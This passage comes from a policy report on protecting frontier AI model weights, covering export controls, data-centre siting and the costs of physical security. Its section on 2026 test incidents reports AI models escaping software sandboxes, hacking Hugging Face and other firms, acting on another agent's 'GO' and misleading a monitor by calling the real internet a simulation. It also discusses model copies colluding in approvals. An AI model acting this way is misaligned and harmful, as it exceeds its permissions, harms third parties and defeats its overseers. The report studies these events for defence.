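The three measures lead to different results in the same situations:

| Situation | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Order to Anthropic (12 June 2026) | Remote-access rule |
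|---|---|---|---|
| A Brazilian company wants a copy of covered weights in Germany | Licence, normally refused | Licence | No licence |
| A customer in France sends questions to a model on US servers | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| A permanent employee from India works with the weights in San Francisco | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| A Chinese company rents 1,000 H100 chips in Malaysia to run a model | No licence for running models | Not covered | Licence for the data centre's chips |

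Location checks cannot show who rents a chip, so to enforce the November rule, BIS relies on data centres and exporters to find out who ultimately owns their customers. A customer that hides its ownership well could still go undetected, and a group of separate companies might each claim to be too small to matter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill Bill Foster co-sponsored, deals with chips that leave their approved location. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination.

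The bill leaves the choice of mechanism largely to the department. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location checks based on network delay. Any one of them would satisfy the law, so the department could rely on audits alone, and no chip would have to report its location. The bill also requires reliable verification only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible at the time, so the semiconductor industry could keep arguing about feasibility after the bill became law.

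Rehman, who claims no legal experience, objects that "periodic" audits may be announced in advance, so an owner could move the evidence first. The criticism is fair, especially for smuggled chips, because a dishonest owner could borrow chips for the day of the count unless inspectors also checked serial numbers. The department could fix this by requiring short-notice inspections in its regulations.

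The Act keeps the diffusion rule's idea of asking for location evidence. Under that rule, companies that wanted approval to run large data centres in particular countries would have had to explain how they could verify that their chips had stayed there. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave "ping times to nearby secure servers" as an example. The Act would require location evidence generally, not just as part of an application.

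Supporters have tried to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Opponents want to keep chip controls out of the bill. *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (Tiahrt, 2026) argues that the controls would harm the US chip industry. Beijing denounced three export-control measures as a threat to global supply chains when legislators moved to add them to the bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

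On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to attach three of them to the defence bill. The most prominent is the AI Overwatch Act, which would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Rehman wrote in November that the Chip Security Act was also part of the negotiations. As of 5 December, Congress had not passed the defence bill, and it was still uncertain whether the final text would require location checks.

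### Reasons to host frontier models abroad

A rule could require the most advanced models to stay inside the United States, but developers have practical reasons to build elsewhere. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes several. Large AI data centres can need gigawatts of electricity, and connecting to the US grid takes years in some regions. Local opposition is growing, and some counties have stopped approving new sites. Governments in the Gulf offer plentiful energy, fast permits and money from their sovereign wealth funds.

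The advantage in speed is limited, because Brookings also finds that the United States is among the fastest countries at supplying power to new data centres. Distance from users matters more for a service that answers questions, which responds faster if its servers are nearby, than for a training run, which can happen almost anywhere.

Serving customers gives a developer the best reason to spread its sites around the world, but each of those sites needs a copy of the model's weights. Training could stay in one place, but it needs so much power that a developer may look abroad for it. A developer could reduce the risk to its most capable models by running only less capable ones at foreign sites, but customers abroad would then get slower answers from the best models.

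There is also a diplomatic case for secure American-backed sites. Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that such sites would give allies an alternative to Chinese providers and preserve US influence over important infrastructure. But Brookings warns that a host government could also use a large data centre as leverage in a dispute, since the owner cannot easily move it.

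The host country's laws may also let its government demand data or changes to how a site operates. A developer could encrypt the weights to protect them from an ordinary burglar, but it would be in a much weaker position against a state that can lawfully enter the building. A site may also be attacked, as when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. No agreement with a host government could have guaranteed their safety, and the guards and walls that protect weights from theft offer little protection from a drone.

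Brookings received funding for the project from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres. The paper nevertheless says more about the risks of foreign sites than about their benefits. It concludes that the useful question is which work can go to which countries and under what conditions, and leaves the answer to later papers.

### Shared buildings

A developer that rents space abroad may also have to worry about who else uses the building. In a colocation data centre, several companies lease racks in the same building and share its power, cooling and network connections. Shah and Feldman report that this arrangement accounts for more than 90% of public data centres and about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. An American company's servers could be inches from those of a Chinese company that must cooperate with its government's intelligence services.

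The neighbour's staff already have badges for the building, so they would not need to break in. Shah and Feldman describe how a tenant or a maintenance contractor could plant a listening device nearby or swap a component for an altered one. Shared management and cooling systems can also have software flaws that let one tenant interfere with another. Demand for space is so strong that companies have little choice of building, and landlords rarely disclose who the other tenants are.

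Shah and Feldman do not cite a case in which someone stole weights this way, so their argument rests on the opportunity for theft. That opportunity is real, because researchers with physical access to servers have extracted attestation keys for little money. Leasing a whole building would remove neighbouring tenants, but contractors would still have access.

The US government could block foreign ownership of domestic data centres or ban certain equipment from them. The Commerce Department drafted restrictions on Chinese equipment in US data centres, but the administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing. US regulators have less power over data centres abroad, but developers can make their own contracts stricter, for example by requiring a landlord to name the other tenants before they sign a lease. The diffusion rule's requirement for separate devices would have helped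 only partly, since a dedicated server can still be in a shared room.

### Copied weights still need chips

The main objection to legal limits on weights is that nobody can see a file cross a border. A customs officer can find a crate of chips, but a copy of the weights can leave over an encrypted connection that looks like any other traffic. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acknowledged this problem in the diffusion rule, warning cloud companies of a "substantial risk" that customers would export weights because of their "digital nature".

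Supporters of chip controls can reply that stolen weights do nothing until someone runs them. Running a model takes chips, electricity and a building, all of which are easier to detect than a file. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers to running advanced models, as well as training them, in its justification for the remote-access rule. Brookings says that data centres are costly to conceal.

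How well this reply works depends on how much the thief wants to do. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two standard servers with eight chips each could hold the 1-terabyte model from the start of the report, with some space left for working data. Those 16 chips would fit in a small room. A customer could run 47 such copies without reaching the remote-access rule's licence threshold of roughly 760 chips, and each copy can answer many questions at once.

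A small group that wanted help with a cyberattack or a weapon could therefore run the stolen model without attracting attention, and chip controls would do little to stop them. Running 10,000 copies, for instance to automate AI research, would take 160,000 chips and a very large power supply. Chip controls could make that slower and more expensive, and the site would be hard to hide.

Even at that scale, a state can put the site on its own territory, where US inspectors have no authority, and use chips it already has. If the estimate of more than 450,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025 is accurate, and if those chips are comparable to H100s, they would be enough for about 28,000 copies. But a company that ran a stolen model on them would have fewer chips left for training and serving its own models, so a chip shortage limits the benefit of a theft even when it cannot prevent one.

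Legal limits can do more before a theft than after it. Law-abiding developers and cloud companies will follow rules about where to store weights and how to guard the building, which leaves fewer badly protected sites to steal from. The diffusion rule's storage requirements would have worked this way. Since they were withdrawn, US export rules no longer set a general security standard for buildings that hold private weights, and developers mostly decide for themselves how well to guard the copies they keep abroad.

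## How physical barriers hold against remote theft and AI-assisted intrusion

The table compares how six physical measures protect model weights against different kinds of loss, assuming that each works as designed and that the company uses nothing else. "Stops" means the attacker has to find another way in, "slows" means the theft takes longer or needs an extra step, and "detects" means someone has a good chance of noticing. A dash means the measure does not address that kind of loss.

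| Kind of loss | Distance check on staff tokens | Chip location check | Keys only for verified hardware | Air gap | Outbound cap | Guarded rooms and two-person rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the weights over a network | Slows | – | Slows | Stops | Slows | Slows |
| An intruder steals a decryption key over a network | Slows | – | Slows | Stops | – | Slows |
| A thief takes disks or machines | – | Detects | Slows | – | – | Slows |
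| An employee copies the weights to a disk | – | – | Slows | – | – | Detects |
| An altered part or program sends the weights out | – | – | Detects | Slows | Slows | – |
| An AI model inside the barrier sends the weights out | – | – | Slows | Slows | Slows | – |
| A customer trains an imitation on the model's answers | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Research ideas leak through staff | – | – | – | – | – | Slows |

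The air gap is the only physical barrier that completely stops any kind of attack, and it stops only theft over a network. It only slows theft through a tampered component, which may already be inside the gap and could hide data on a disk that staff carry out, as in past air-gap breaches.

Restricting decryption keys to verified hardware slows someone who steals a disk, but the thief can still wait for the key to leak or attack the hardware directly. The same measure can detect that a program has been altered, because its fingerprint changes, but it misses malicious code that was already in the approved version.

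A distance check only slows remote theft, because an intruder who controls a terminal can wait for its user to arrive. Guarded rooms slow remote theft because staff, and anyone using their logins, can reach the systems only from inside those rooms. A location check can show that a chip has moved or stopped replying, but it cannot detect a missing disk.

The table omits legal limits because they do not physically obstruct any of these losses. Thieves can choose the easiest method, so a company with a perfect air gap but no guards gives them a reason to steal the disks instead.

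### Software flaws become cheaper to find

Firewalls, logins and sandboxes (confined environments for running untrusted programs) rely on software to enforce their rules. They work until an attacker finds a flaw in that software, and finding one used to require scarce experts.

AI has made such flaws much easier to find. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a policy paper, notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview identified thousands of serious vulnerabilities, while AI models a year earlier were finding them in single and double digits. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI planned to give only trusted testers access to the model's most powerful hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

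Cheaper flaws weaken layered defences faster than one might expect. RAND's benchmark for SL4 has four independent layers of security. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each one. The chance of getting through all four is

0.1⁴ = 1 in 10,000

If AI raises the chance for each layer to 50%, the result is

0.5⁴ = 1 in 16

These percentages are invented, and real layers are rarely fully independent. But if they were, an attacker who became five times as likely to get through each of the four layers would be 625 times as likely to get through all of them. A missing cable does not weaken as a barrier in this way, because an attacker cannot install one by finding more flaws.

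Defenders can also use AI. The signatories of an August letter expected AI to carry out more cyberattacks, and more complicated ones, in the following months, but they also wrote that it was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A developer can search its own code for weaknesses before an attacker does, though it then has to install each fix on every affected machine.

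### The test incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the test measured the models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The models were looking for answers to the test, which they inferred Hugging Face might have.

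The failed boundary was in software. The test machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared internal service that did, and the models exploited previously unknown flaws in that service. OpenAI (2026) disclosed later that month that the models had also used accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, the models gained administrator access to a research cluster.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in its own records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

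Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes this incident to a configuration error. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during tests in May. Willison (2026) notes that Irregular, the company running those tests, was also involved in the incidents at the other three developers. The cases are therefore weaker evidence about the industry as a whole than four unrelated failures would be.

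Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. No isolation failed, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

### The case for air-gapped testing

Several security experts concluded that developers should test their most capable hacking models behind a real air gap. "You need true air gap so that these agents can't jump," Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture told Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*. Andrew Scott of Todyl, a security vendor, said developers should "definitely" consider it. Both work for companies that sell security services, but their argument is sound, because a sandbox that allows even one connection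 gives a persistent model something to attack.

An air gap would have helped with both causes of the incidents. If a room has no outside cable or radio link, a wrong setting cannot connect it to the internet. A model that exploited a flaw in a shared service could take over that service but could not reach anything outside the room. The developer would have to load any software needed for the test before it began.

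OpenAI responded to the incident by tightening its software isolation, but did not announce an air gap. It now requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one. Two independent layers of network controls surround them. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who found that an off-the-shelf virtual machine could not contain a modern hacking model. OpenAI's extra layers address part of this criticism, but they are also software.

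The location of the air gap matters as much as its strength. A gap around OpenAI's whole research network would have protected Hugging Face, but the models could still have reached OpenAI's own cluster. The SL5 Standard's separate enclaves for weights address this by adding a second boundary inside the first.

These incidents show that models can defeat software isolation that a leading developer had tested and trusted. They do not show whether an air gap would stop a determined AI attacker from stealing weights, because the models were pursuing test answers and were not behind a physical gap.

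### Limits that AI does not change

Distance checks rely on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, and a more capable model cannot change that. It also cannot send data through a cable that does not exist, or push more bits through fixed hardware than the hardware can carry.

The OpenAI incident shows why a hardware cap is valuable when detection is slow. An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access in late May, but the alert that led OpenAI to uncover the models' activity came on 19 July. If an intruder had sent data out continuously for the 54 days from 26 May until then, the invented company's cap of 2.7 gigabytes a day would have limited the loss to about 150 gigabytes, far short of the 1,000 that a thief was assumed to need.

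OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Such monitoring could shorten the time a thief has.

### Weak points in the barrier

Many devices that enforce physical limits, such as badge readers, encryptors and key-storage devices, run software that needs occasional updates and may contain flaws that AI could find. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI warns that attackers may target the security controls themselves. These risks are another reason to set limits in simple hardware that people can change only in person.

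AI may also make it easier to deceive the people who operate a barrier. An attacker who cannot reach an air-gapped machine might use AI to write convincing messages to the staff who run it, or to imitate a manager's voice on the phone. During the Hugging Face incident, AI agents considered persuading a person as well as attacking software. One agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected to contacting the owner without explicit consent.

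Some agents also accepted other agents' instructions too readily. One had doubts about running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board, which it treated as authorisation. A company that requires approval for work on its weights therefore needs an approval channel that AI models cannot write to, such as a physical switch in a guarded room.

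Automated monitors can make similar mistakes. Anthropic tested one of its new monitors on the record of the Claude Mythos 5 incident, in which the model kept describing the real internet as a simulation. The monitor accepted this reasoning and missed the incident, though Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

### When the model is the insider

An AI model working on a company's internal systems has some of an employee's access, but none of the vetting in the SL5 Standard applies to it. It cannot pick up a disk or plug in a cable, so physical barriers still limit what it can do alone. But it could try to send data out through permitted connections or persuade someone to carry the data out.

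In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The tests were simulated hacking exercises, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software surrounding its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. These reductions help, but a company guarding its most valuable weights cannot assume that a model will always behave safely.

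Two-person rules may be less reliable when copies of one AI model give both approvals. The copies share the same training, so if one is willing to approve a forbidden transfer, the other probably is too. Some copies in the OpenAI incident did refuse to join in, but a human should still give at least one approval.

Requiring signed code only partly solves the problem. Thiergart and colleagues point out that current AI chips cannot prevent someone from combining individually authorised operations to get data out. A model inside an enclave might find such a combination even if it could not run its own program, which makes the outbound cap more important.

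After its incident, OpenAI also restricted access to the weights of the research model responsible. It moved the saved versions into isolated storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps protect against outside thieves and against another model or researcher running the model again without permission.

### Imitation from permitted answers

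Imitation is the only row in the table with every cell blank, because the imitator uses answers that the company meant to send. Those answers are also too small for a cap on outbound data to matter.

An air gap can reduce how many people receive a model's answers. If the model serves only a company's own staff, anyone trying to imitate it has to recruit one of them or break in. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list a model's outputs among the assets to protect. But the air gap loses this benefit once the company sells the same model to the public.

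An imitation of a model is usually worth less than a stolen copy, because the imitator has to pay for training and reproduces only some of the original's abilities. Stolen weights give the thief all of those abilities immediately, so a company that offers its model to the public still has good reason to guard the weights.

### Leaks of research ideas

Ideas for building better models are harder to confine than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), describes how these ideas spread through code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone can learn an idea by glancing at a screen or hearing a careless remark at a conference. The report identifies 44 ways outsiders could obtain them.

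The ideas can be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite evidence that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over a year, this multiplies the effect of each chip by

2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

Someone who stole a year's worth of these ideas could match a model's performance with a little over a third of the computing power, so such theft could also weaken restrictions on chips.

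The experts the RAND team consulted rated spying through people and exploiting weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The report's main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing information so that few people know a complete idea. The report defines five levels of protection for ideas, separate from the five for weights. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds a programme against insider threats and formal rules for classifying data. The top two could require shielded, isolated facilities and limits on researchers' travel and communication.

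Barriers around weights also help protect a company's ideas, because someone who studies a stolen model may be able to work out some of the methods behind it. A company that thinks attackers are more likely to target its weights than its ideas might use the fourth security level for the weights and the second for the ideas.

### Newly found weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers.

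The companies have not published their methods, so outsiders cannot judge how soon the weaknesses might matter. Three days before the statement, the NSA had urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials saw no immediate threat but researchers expected the attacks to improve.

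Physical measures depend on cryptography to very different degrees:

| Measure | What cryptography does | What would remain if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Distance check | Identifies the token that replied | Evidence that some device is nearby |
| Chip location check | Identifies the chip that replied | Evidence that some machine is within range |
| Keys only for verified hardware | Signs the hardware's report and protects the key on its way | Almost nothing |
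| Links and disks between sites | Hides the weights in transit | Guards and sealed containers |
| Air gap, outbound cap, two people in a room | Nothing essential | The whole barrier |

Splitting an encryption key between custodians also works against AI-assisted intrusion, because a single share reveals nothing about the key, however much computing power a thief has. But the weights are still only as secure as the cipher used to encrypt them.

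Symmetric ciphers, which use the same key to encrypt and decrypt, usually protect large files such as weights. The most common is AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an improved attack on a version of AES with fewer scrambling steps than the real one. The attack does not affect systems in use.

The December statement does not name the weak methods. Post-quantum standards mainly replace the older methods for signatures and key exchange, so those are the most likely to be affected. An attacker who recorded a key exchange today might be able to decrypt it later and open a stolen copy of the weights.

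Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems sooner. AI chips may take longer because the keys that prove their identity are installed at the factory. Chips already in data centres may need new firmware, and some may have to be replaced.

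## Operational costs of physical restrictions

Physical barriers slow down staff as well as thieves. Buildings, shielding and guards cost money, but slower research may be the bigger drawback because AI companies compete on speed.

### One training script in two laboratories

Suppose a researcher wants to change the order in which a model sees its training data. In an ordinary laboratory with internet access, she downloads a software library, writes a script, asks a colleague to review it and starts a run that afternoon. When the run crashes, she logs in to the machine, fixes the fault and restarts the run, perhaps several times before evening.

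Under the SL5 Standard, the library has to pass through the staging area before she can use it. She can then write the script in the outer network and try it on a lower-risk model kept outside the Weight Enclaves. Before the script can run on the protected weights, the company has to test and cryptographically sign it. Thiergart and colleagues extend the signing rule to the small programs that carry out individual operations on the AI chips, so any change that requires a new program of this kind also requires another signature.

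If the run crashes inside the enclave, she cannot log in and try fixes, because the rules forbid interactive coding there. She gets whatever error reports fit within the outbound cap, corrects the script outside, and sends it through testing and signing again.

The working hours in this table are invented, because Thiergart and colleagues give no durations for these steps and no one has published a measurement of the slowdown.

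| Step | Connected laboratory | SL5 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in the library | A few minutes | 4 hours |
| Write the script | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Check and approve it | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| Fix three faults, half an hour each | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours, plus 24 hours of repeated checks |
| Total | 6.5 hours | 41.5 hours |

The change takes more than six times as long, and 24 of the 35 extra hours come from repeating the checks after each fault. If tests on the lower-risk model catch two of the three faults, the total falls to 25.5 hours. If the company also automates most of the checking, cutting it from eight hours to one, the total falls to 11.5 hours. But some faults appear only at full scale, and faster checks may miss more.

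Researchers who study a model's inner workings would probably lose the most. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers per token at 2 bytes per number, would generate 2 megabytes of internal data per token, roughly half a million times the size of the token's text. Under the cap of 2.7 gigabytes a day from the earlier example, researchers could export the internal data for 1,350 tokens a day, or about two pages of writing. They could instead analyse the data inside the enclave and send out only results, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. But each new analysis would need signed code, and researchers doing exploratory work often don't know what to look for until they have examined the data.

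The outer network has no internet access, and Red Zones may not contain cameras, microphones or video-conferencing equipment, so colleagues at two sites could not hold a video call from their desks. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies.

Preparation can reduce the disruption of isolating a network. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, a list of ideas for a company's chief information security officer, recommends recording which websites employees use, with their consent, and finding a replacement for each. Wikipedia, for example, is easy to download. The company can also try out a secure way of working with the weights before it has to isolate its network, so that it can correct mistakes while staff can still go back to the old way.

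### Training across several sites

The SL5 Standard requires large transfers between Weight Enclaves to go by encrypted disk, which still allows plenty of data to move. Transporting 2,000 gigabytes on a 12-hour journey gives an average rate of about 370 megabits per second, more than 1,400 times the rate of the capped line in the earlier example.

Training one model across several sites would be slow if couriers carried the updates between them. If the machines exchanged updates over a network every ten seconds, an illustrative figure, they would make 8,640 exchanges a day, whereas a courier could make one or two. Between deliveries, each site would have to train its own copy of the model, and the copies would diverge.

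Thiergart and colleagues' speculative example of daily exchanges is about reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This kind of training may tolerate delay better than most because separate sites can generate attempts without constant contact. But the attempts would come from a model up to a day out of date.

Thiergart and colleagues call training across sites a key open question and accept that it "may prove infeasible" under the disk rule. If so, a company would have to train its most sensitive models at one site and find enough electricity there.

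### Who could use a sealed inference centre

In May 2025, Thiergart listed as an unsolved problem whether a company could continue to serve models to users at all under SL5. RAND's design for a secure inference data centre, published 15 months later, suggests a company could do so for users who accept little connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

Strict physical restrictions suit people whose questions can wait and whose needs rarely change. An intelligence analyst could submit a batch of documents in the evening and read the results the next morning. A weapons laboratory could use the same model for a year to check calculations. A programmer who exchanges hundreds of short messages a day with an AI assistant could not work this way, and neither could a company that wants its model to search the web or wants to use the latest version.

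Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes small government-backed pilot sites that run models but do not train them from scratch. These sites could serve government clients and also provide "emergency" storage for a model that is found to be dangerous only after training. Even a slow and inconvenient facility would be valuable in that case, because the alternative might be to leave the weights where they are.

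### Buildings, shielding and staff

Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026 and will spend $6 billion on a single new campus in Louisiana. Nevo's figure is large compared with those sums, but affordable for the richest companies. Worldwide location checks would cost far less, at an estimated $12.5 million a year at most.

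Nevo's estimate combines the cost of security with the cost of the chips, power and cooling that any large AI site needs. There is no public estimate of how much more an SL5 site would cost than an ordinary one of the same size, or of what a small pilot site would cost.

The price of shielding is not public, although the technical requirement is. Racks in the Weight Enclaves have to weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a wide range of frequencies, so that at most one ten-billionth of a signal's power escapes. The specification may still change, so a builder could not yet give a firm quote.

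Staffing costs are also unpublished, but the two-person rule allows a rough estimate of the number of staff needed. Keeping two people in a Red Zone at all times takes 2 × 168 = 336 staff hours a week, or 8.4 full-time jobs at 40 hours each, excluding holiday cover. Ten zones staffed around the clock would need 84 people, not counting escorts for visitors. If all 84 held the highest clearance, they would far outnumber the 20 custodians in the earlier example, and the risk of two corrupt insiders would be higher. A company can save money by closing its offices at night and keeping the number of zones small.

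No public figure exists for what the vetting would cost per person. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the AI industry. Moving everyone to one remote, guarded site would simplify security, but she expects that very few leading engineers would agree to live there.

### Lead times

The SL5 Task Force's goal of readiness by 2028 or 2029 includes being able to switch to SL5 within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the task force, gives a range of three to six months. Switching that quickly is possible only if the slowest work is already complete.

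Chips are probably the slowest part. Designers have to include security features before they send a chip's final design to the factory, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developing these features takes years. A developer therefore has to persuade chip makers to add them long before it can buy the chips. One of the draft's open questions is whether suitable chips will exist in time.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, finds that it is simpler and cheaper to build security features into a data centre from the start than to add them later, and that some cannot be added later. Companies are building data centres at a record rate, so many of the sites they will use in 2029 are already planned or under construction.

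Replacing foreign suppliers would take longer still. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving the supply chains for data-centre components to the United States will take years, and notes that most chip fabrication and packaging happens in Taiwan. Thiergart does not think there is time for this and wants other controls, such as careful inspection of parts, to compensate.

At the end of 2026, the target is one to three years away. The Institute for Security and Technology itself thinks that unless the industry changes course, it will probably automate AI research before it reaches SL5.

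### Slower patches and outside help

Some physical measures also create security problems. A connected computer can install a security fix within hours of its release, but on an isolated one, someone first has to bring the fix in, screen it, test it and sign it. Precision Federal, a company that sells isolated AI systems, says its customers keep the model and software they choose for months. If a site updates every three months, a new fix waits 45 days on average before anyone begins to install it.

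The first attack method on Nevo's list is exploiting software flaws that already have a fix. An air gap makes these flaws harder to reach from outside, but malware on an infected disk, a dishonest employee or an AI model already on the network can still exploit them. Delays in installing fixes matter more as AI finds flaws faster. A site can reduce the risk by running less software, which leaves fewer programs to fix.

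Physical restrictions also slow down outside help. If cooling software fails at an ordinary data centre, the supplier's engineer can log in from home. At an SL5 site, the engineer would have to travel there, leave their phone and laptop at the door, and work beside an escort. The company could train its own staff to make common repairs, but it cannot employ an expert on every piece of equipment.

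FAI points out that the value of lost computing time complicates decisions about how to contain and recover from a suspected break-in. Assuming each chip's time is worth $2 an hour, shutting down 100,000 chips to look for an intruder would cost $4.8 million a day. Managers may be tempted to keep the chips running. Outside investigators could shorten the search, but they would first need clearance or an escort.

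### When a site is destroyed

Gathering the weights in a few guarded buildings makes them easier to protect from theft but also easier to destroy. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that in March 2026 Iranian drones or missiles struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain, interrupting banking, payments and delivery services across the region. People in the industry believe these were the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a war.

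A data centre's cooling units and generators are usually out in the open. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told the Financial Times that destroying some of the cooling units can take a whole site offline. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that data centres in the Middle East might need missile defence.

Amazon divides each cloud region into "availability zones", separate data centres that back one another up, which protects customers from a fire in one building. But TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, so recovery plans that relied on a neighbouring zone failed. In September, Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of the zones. Its Bahrain region was still effectively offline.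 Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

For model weights, each backup site is also another place to steal from. Suppose, with invented figures, that each site has a 1% chance of destruction and a 2% chance of theft in a year. With one site, the company has a 1% chance of losing its only copy. With two, the chance of losing both is

0.01² = 0.01%

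but the chance of at least one theft nearly doubles, to

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4%

The first calculation assumes that the two risks are independent, which was not true of the Emirati zones. A second site therefore helps most if it is far away, preferably in another country or at least another region.

An encrypted disk in a distant vault is a cheaper compromise. It needs no chips or network connection, and the company can split the key among several custodians. But a disk restores only the weights. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) treats "continuity of compute", meaning that data centres keep working through an attack or accident, as critically important to the country. If hospitals and emergency services depend on a model, the company needs a second site that can run it, and must pay to guard that site too.

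### Whether automated research lowers the cost

Isolation would plausibly be less of a burden for a company close to fully automating AI research, the main case that the SL5 Standard considers. If AI agents write and run most of the experiments, fewer people need to enter the Red Zones, so the company has fewer people to vet and escort, and fewer have to give up their phones. Staff who lose access to outside AI tools can use the company's own models instead. If the company gains more from faster research than from paying customers, it also loses less by keeping its best model off the public internet.

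The counterargument is that isolation becomes a bigger burden when other work gets faster. In the earlier example, the researcher took four hours to write her script and the SL5 checks took eight. If an agent writes the script in four minutes, the eight hours of checks account for nearly all of the total time. Agents may also produce hundreds of changes a day, and every change meant for an enclave needs testing and a signature. The company could let AI do the testing, but then it would depend on AI models to catch sabotage by other models.

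How much physical restrictions slow a company's research depends largely on how much of its agents' work needs the protected weights. Experiments on smaller models can run in the outer network without waiting for a signature, so a company that does most of its research that way would lose little, while one that constantly retrains its largest model would lose much more. The Institute for Progress found in August 2026 that evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but that it is less clear how much this will speed up AI development. It is therefore hard to estimate how much progress a company would lose by waiting eight hours for a check.

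### Bearing the cost while rivals do not

A company that isolates its research alone may fall behind. Suppose it is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and isolation slows its research by 20%. It then loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, and the rival catches up after

3 / 0.2 = 15 months

If isolation halves an AI developer's speed, its lead over competitors lasts only six months. These figures are invented, but they show why managers would want to know how much isolation slows work before committing to it. Anthropic built its prototype isolated environments largely to measure this slowdown.

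Theft could also destroy a company's lead, and much faster, so the company has some reason to pay for security whatever its rivals do. But a foreign intelligence service that steals the weights will probably not give them to the company's American competitors, and much of the damage falls on other people. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state planting hidden flaws in a model to exploit in a future war, which would not affect the developer's profits in peacetime. IAPS likewise expects companies to spend too little on security because they do not bear all the harm from a breach.

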